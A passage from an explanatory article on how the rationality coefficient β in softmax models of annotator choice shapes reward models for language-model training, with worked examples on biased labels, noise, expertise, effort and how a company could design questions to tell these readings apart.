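| 60% | 0.002 |

The learner trains a reward model on the labels, using each label's β in the softmax formula. A label with a low β has little effect on the fitted rewards. The researchers then use the reward model to train a language model, which learns to give answers that score highly.

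This can succeed where a fixed β fails. Suppose, for example, that three labels favour the worse answer to a question and one favours the better answer.

| β for the three wrong labels | β for the correct label | Fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Worse answer ahead by 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Worse answer ahead by 11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | Better answer ahead by 1.6 |

The correct label wins if its β is more than three times as large as the β of each wrong label. Lowering all four coefficients together doesn't help.

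The experiments used the same proportion of labels. The researchers simulated all the annotators by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 questions covering eight biases, with ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking as the judge. The larger one, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, with the much smaller Mistral-7B as the judge.

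On CogBias, the trained model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. Models trained with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 did so less than 2% of the time. On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, while fixed values led to 9 or 10%. It also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions this gain was not statistically significant.

On CogBias, the method's accuracy fell from 82.7% when half the labels were biased to 53.5% when five in six were. With a fixed β, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 1.8%.

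Horter and colleagues also tried setting β from the question alone, ignoring which answer the annotator chose. Accuracy on BRU fell to 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. Because of the one-half limit, if β is the same for both answers to a question, the majority's answer still gets the higher reward, however low β is. The method therefore works only because β depends on which answer the annotator chose.

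### A training weight, not a model of choice

This dependence means that the formula no longer gives the probability of a choice. Suppose the better answer is ahead by one unit, and the judge's estimates lead to a β of 1 if the annotator picks it and 0.1 if she picks the other. The formula gives

P(better answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73

P(worse answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1)) = 0.48

An annotator must pick one answer or the other, so these probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.21. The formula also can't predict her choice, because finding the right β requires knowing what she chose. β has become a training weight that controls how much a label influences the reward model. That may be a good use for it, but β doesn't measure the annotator's noise, skill or effort.

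In these experiments, the judge also supplied the information that corrected the learner, because the labels alone favoured the biased answer to every question. The method improved accuracy by at most one point for the bias types on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time, and by more than 80 points for those on which it was right more than 85% of the time. For CogBias, the researchers used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to correct the judge where it tended to get the direction wrong.

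Relying on a judge is reasonable for questions with a correct answer, such as the one about Linda. It is more worrying when people disagree about values, because a judge could dismiss a sincere preference as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally.

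### Putting the bias in the model

A learner can discount biased answers and still have a proper model of choice. One way is to add a term b for the pull of the bias:

log [P(better) / P(worse)] = β × d + b

With b added, the model can give the worse answer a higher probability of being picked than the better one. For example, with β = 1, a reward difference of 1 and b = −2.1, the probability that a person picks the worse answer is 75%.

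Suppose the learner knows β and b, and knows that one answer is better by one unit, but not which one. Each choice of the answer that the bias works against raises the odds that this answer is better by a factor of 5.8. Each choice of the other answer lowers those odds by a factor of 1.3. Three choices with the bias and one against it therefore raise the odds that the answer the bias works against is better by a factor of 2.8. Horter and colleagues also give more weight to choices that resist the bias, but in this model the weights follow from an account of how people choose.

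A bias can even make choices more informative. *Human irrationality* reports a simulation in which a driver merges between two cars. The learner had to work out which of four reward functions she had, each placing a different value on speed. A driver who planned 7 steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. One who planned only 3 or 5 steps ahead left the road to overtake the car in front if she valued speed highly, and otherwise merged normally.

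When the learner knew how far ahead the driver planned, it gained 0.696 units of information from a driver who looked 3 steps ahead, 0.562 from one who looked 5 ahead and 0.004 from one who looked 7 ahead. Identifying one of four equally likely reward functions takes 1.39 units, so the most short-sighted driver provided about half the information needed. In tests on small random decision problems, every type of bias except a distorted view of gains and losses was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

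The advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When it treated biased people as softmax choosers with β = 10, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better, though the researchers note that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it.

Choices alone can't supply that model. If annotators pick an answer 75% of the time, it may be 1.1 units better than the alternative and the annotators unbiased, or one unit worse and the annotators biased towards it by 2.1 units. The researchers used simulated people partly because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check which explanation is right.

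## One record of erratic choices under each reading

Even if a learner can't look up the reward, the answers to some questions depend on which reading of β is right. Suppose a company has a record of 100 comparisons between the same two replies to a customer's question. Reply A is longer because it includes a useful detail that reply B omits. Annotators picked A 60 times and B 40 times, but nobody recorded who gave which answer. The log-odds of picking A are log(60/40) = 0.405, so β times the reward difference is 0.405.

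The company measures reward in pence, so a difference of 4 means that A is worth 4 pence more than B to the person choosing. A costs one penny more to generate, and the company wants to know whether to send A.

### Near-indifference or noise

If β is 4, the reward difference is 0.10 and the company loses about 0.90 pence each time it sends A. If β is 0.1, the difference is 4.05 and the company gains 3.05 pence. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden", since in the second the annotators have trouble seeing a difference that matters to them.

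Repeating the same comparison wouldn't settle the question. With 100 answers, the true share of A could plausibly be between 50% and 69%, but at β = 4 even 69% implies a difference of only 0.2 pence. If the company had to decide now and thought the two values of β equally likely, it should send A, because it could gain more than it could lose. Sending A is the better choice whenever the probability of β = 0.1 is above 23%.

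A better question puts a known price on A. Suppose the company deducts a penny from an annotator's pay each time she picks A. The log-odds become

β × (difference − 1) = 0.405 − β

At β = 4, the share of A falls to 3%. At β = 0.1, it falls only to 58%. Out of 20 such questions, annotators would pick A about once in the first case and 12 times in the second. Hess describes the same idea for an analyst, who fixes the weight on cost at −1 so that the other weights become amounts of money, and then estimates the scale.

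β may be low because the annotator has trouble judging the replies, or because she judges them well but hardly cares about a penny. The price doesn't show which, but the company can still use her answers, because in both cases they show what she would give up for A.

If charging a price is impractical, response times are a weaker substitute. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, and its response time carried 0.035 bits. Even with response times, a learner would still need many answers.

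### Larger differences and better annotators

The company could distinguish softmax noise from lapses by asking annotators to compare two replies where the better one has five extra useful details rather than one. If each detail is worth the same, the reward difference is five times as large. Under softmax noise, the log-odds rise to 2.03 and annotators pick the better reply 88% of the time.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also treats lapses as coin flips. If an annotator otherwise always picks the better reply, picking it 60% of the time means that she flips a coin 80% of the time. She would then pick the better reply 60% of the time in the new pair too. Her answers show that A is better but not by how much. To learn how much, the company would still need to put a price on A. At a price of one penny, she would pick A 60% of the time if it was worth more than that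 to her, and 40% of the time if it was worth less.

Under the expertise reading, the company should ask someone more skilled. An annotator with the same reward function and three times the β would pick A 77% of the time, and one with six times the β would pick it 92% of the time. Differences this large are realistic, at least for perceptual judgments, because the most sensitive person in the experiment with tilted bars had a β six times that of the least sensitive.

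### More time and higher stakes

Under the effort reading, the same annotator should pick A more often when thinking is easier or the stakes are higher. If β = 1/λ, where λ is the price of attention in pennies, then A is worth 0.405 × λ pennies more than B, and the company should send A if λ is above about 2.5. Halving λ, perhaps by highlighting where the replies differ, would double the log-odds of her picking A and raise A's share to 69%.

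The direction of this forecast is more certain than its size. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found in laboratory experiments that people adjust their attention to incentives, but not in the way a constant λ implies. Habit could also make the rise smaller. If half of the 0.405 came from a habit of picking the reply on the left, where A appeared, halving λ would raise the share to 65% instead of 69%.

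More care could also lead annotators to choose A less often. Suppose β is 1 and B is better by one penny, but annotators mistake length for quality, which adds 1.405 to the log-odds in favour of A. The log-odds are again 0.405. If annotators became three times as sensitive to the real difference while the effect of length stayed the same, A's share would fall to 17%.

A bias can also exaggerate a real advantage. If A is better by 0.2 pence and length adds 0.205, taking more care would lower A's share from 60% to 55% if it removed the effect of length, but raise it to 69% if it tripled β and left that effect unchanged. A rising share therefore doesn't rule out a systematic error.

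A more direct test is to shorten A to B's length while keeping the useful detail. In the example where B is really better, A's share would fall to 27%. The company could instead rely on a judge to detect the bias, as Horter and colleagues do.

### The same people again

The record could also come from two groups with settled preferences, 60 people who always want A and 40 who always want B. As before, asking again would distinguish the two cases, because these people would all repeat their answers, while a single noisy annotator would repeat hers only 52% of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the lasting part of a disagreement can be measured by comparing how often two people disagree with how often one person disagrees with herself. For the two groups combined, these rates are 48% and zero. For people who share one reward function and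 are equally noisy, both rates are 48%.

The company's best policy depends on which explanation is correct. If everyone is noisy and A is worth 4.05 pence more, the company should send A to everyone. If people are divided, it should send A only to the 60 who want it, provided A is worth more than a penny to them.

Repeats don't show how many people had no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show how many such people a forced choice can hide, assuming that people without a preference pick at random. In this record, up to 80% of the answers could come from them, with everyone else preferring A. Offering an "about equal" option would make them identifiable.

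Repeating a question can also mislead. An annotator who remembers her earlier answer may repeat it only to seem consistent. One who varies her answers on purpose, as many of Agranov and Ortoleva's students did, may look noisy. Agreement well below 50% would suggest deliberate variation, because a person with a fixed chance of picking A gives the same answer twice at least half the time.

### A learner that distrusts its model

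Suppose the learner starts out assigning a 50% probability to A being better by one penny and 50% to B being better by one penny. If it trusts its model and sets β to 0.405, the 20 extra choices of A raise the odds in favour of A to about 3,300 to 1. If it distrusts the model and sets β to 0.01, the same choices raise the probability that A is better to only 55%.

The 60 to 40 record gives the learner no reason for such distrust, because a softmax rule can fit any single percentage. A third reply, C, makes a test possible. If annotators pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, a single reward function with one β implies that they pick A over C 69% of the time. If they usually pick C over A, no reward function can fit all three results.

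Xing applied a test of this kind to votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. Circular patterns, which no set of rewards can reproduce, accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Chance would produce about 2.5%, and the excess was statistically significant (p = 0.008). The softmax rule was therefore slightly wrong for these votes. The misfit could come from uneven attention or from pooling votes across different people and questions.

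### Conclusions and tests

The table lists what the company would conclude under each reading and how it could test that conclusion. All amounts are in pennies.

| Reading | Value of A over B | Forecast | Best next question | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference (β = 4) | 0.10, so don't send A | 3% pick A if it costs them a penny | Put a price on A | Many people still pick A at that price |
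| Softmax noise (β = 0.1) | 4.05, so send A | 58% pick A at that price; 88% pick the better reply if the difference is five times as large | Put a price on A, then try a pair with a larger difference | Few people pick A at that price, or the share doesn't rise with the difference |
| Lapses | Above zero, size unknown | 60% however large the difference | Try a pair with a much larger difference | The share rises well above 60% |
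| Expertise | 0.405 divided by the annotator's β | 77% from someone with three times the β | Ask someone who does better on questions with known answers | Her share is no higher |
| Effort | 0.405 × λ | The share rises with time or stakes | Ask the same person under better conditions | She takes longer, but the share stays the same |
| Distrust of the model | Close to the learner's prior estimate | About 50% for any pair | Compare both replies with a third | One reward function predicts all three results |
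| Omitted features (two groups) | Positive for 60 people, negative for 40 | Everyone repeats the earlier answer | Ask the same people again | They agree with themselves about 52% of the time |
| Systematic error favouring A | Lower than the softmax estimate, perhaps negative | The share falls when the source of the error is gone | Shorten A but keep the detail | The share stays the same |

### Two readings at once

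Several rows of the table can be true at once. Suppose annotators flip a coin on 10% of questions and otherwise follow the softmax rule. If they pick the better reply 60% of the time overall, the log-odds of their careful answers must be 0.45. When the difference between the replies is five times as large, they will pick the better one 86% of the time, which is hard to tell from the 88% expected without coin flips. The difference would have to be about 20 times as large for the coin flips to be obvious. Annotators would then pick the better reply 95% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% without coin flips.

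People can have lasting disagreements and still choose noisily. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who judged pairs of personalised chatbot replies again after three days preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If the company found the same rate, its record could come from 60 people who each pick A 83% of the time and 40 who each pick it 25% of the time. We would miss the division between these groups if we treated them as one noisy person, and exaggerate it if we took every answer as a settled preference.

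β can even have an intermediate value at which near-indifference and noise matter about equally. At β = 0.405, A is worth exactly one penny more than B, so the company has no reason to prefer either policy. Annotators would then pick A half the time when it cost them a penny.

### Pairs that remain tangled

Skill and effort are hard to separate when different people give the answers. An annotator who picks A 77% of the time may judge replies better than the others or may have tried harder, and Xing notes that β combines attention, effort and acuity. Giving everyone more time helps separate skill from effort only if they use it. Annotators who still pick A at the same rate may have reached the limit of their ability, or they may still not care enough to read closely.

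She may also care more about the detail, which choices alone can't distinguish from a higher β. Putting a price on one option can help separate the two explanations. Suppose most annotators have a β of 0.1 and value A at 4.05 pence more than B. If A costs 4.05 pence, an annotator who shares their tastes but has three times their β will pick it half the time. One who has their β but values the difference three times as much will pick it 69% of the time. This assumes that a penny matters equally to everyone.

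Repeating a question may also fail to separate noise from hidden circumstances like the tea drinker's bad nights. An annotator who wants the longer reply unless she is in a hurry, which happens 40% of the time, will also give the same answer on another day only 52% of the time. The company could ask again within the same session, but she might remember her answer.

Repeating the questions also can't show whether two stable groups want different things or understand the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would give the same answers each time. If they want different replies, the company should give each the kind they want, but if they only read the instructions differently, it should rewrite the instructions and ask again.

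A bias towards long replies and a liking for them are the two explanations that are hardest to tell apart. Shortening A would lower its share in both cases. Giving annotators more time to think would lower it only if they noticed that they had mistaken length for quality, so a share that stayed at 60% would fit either explanation.
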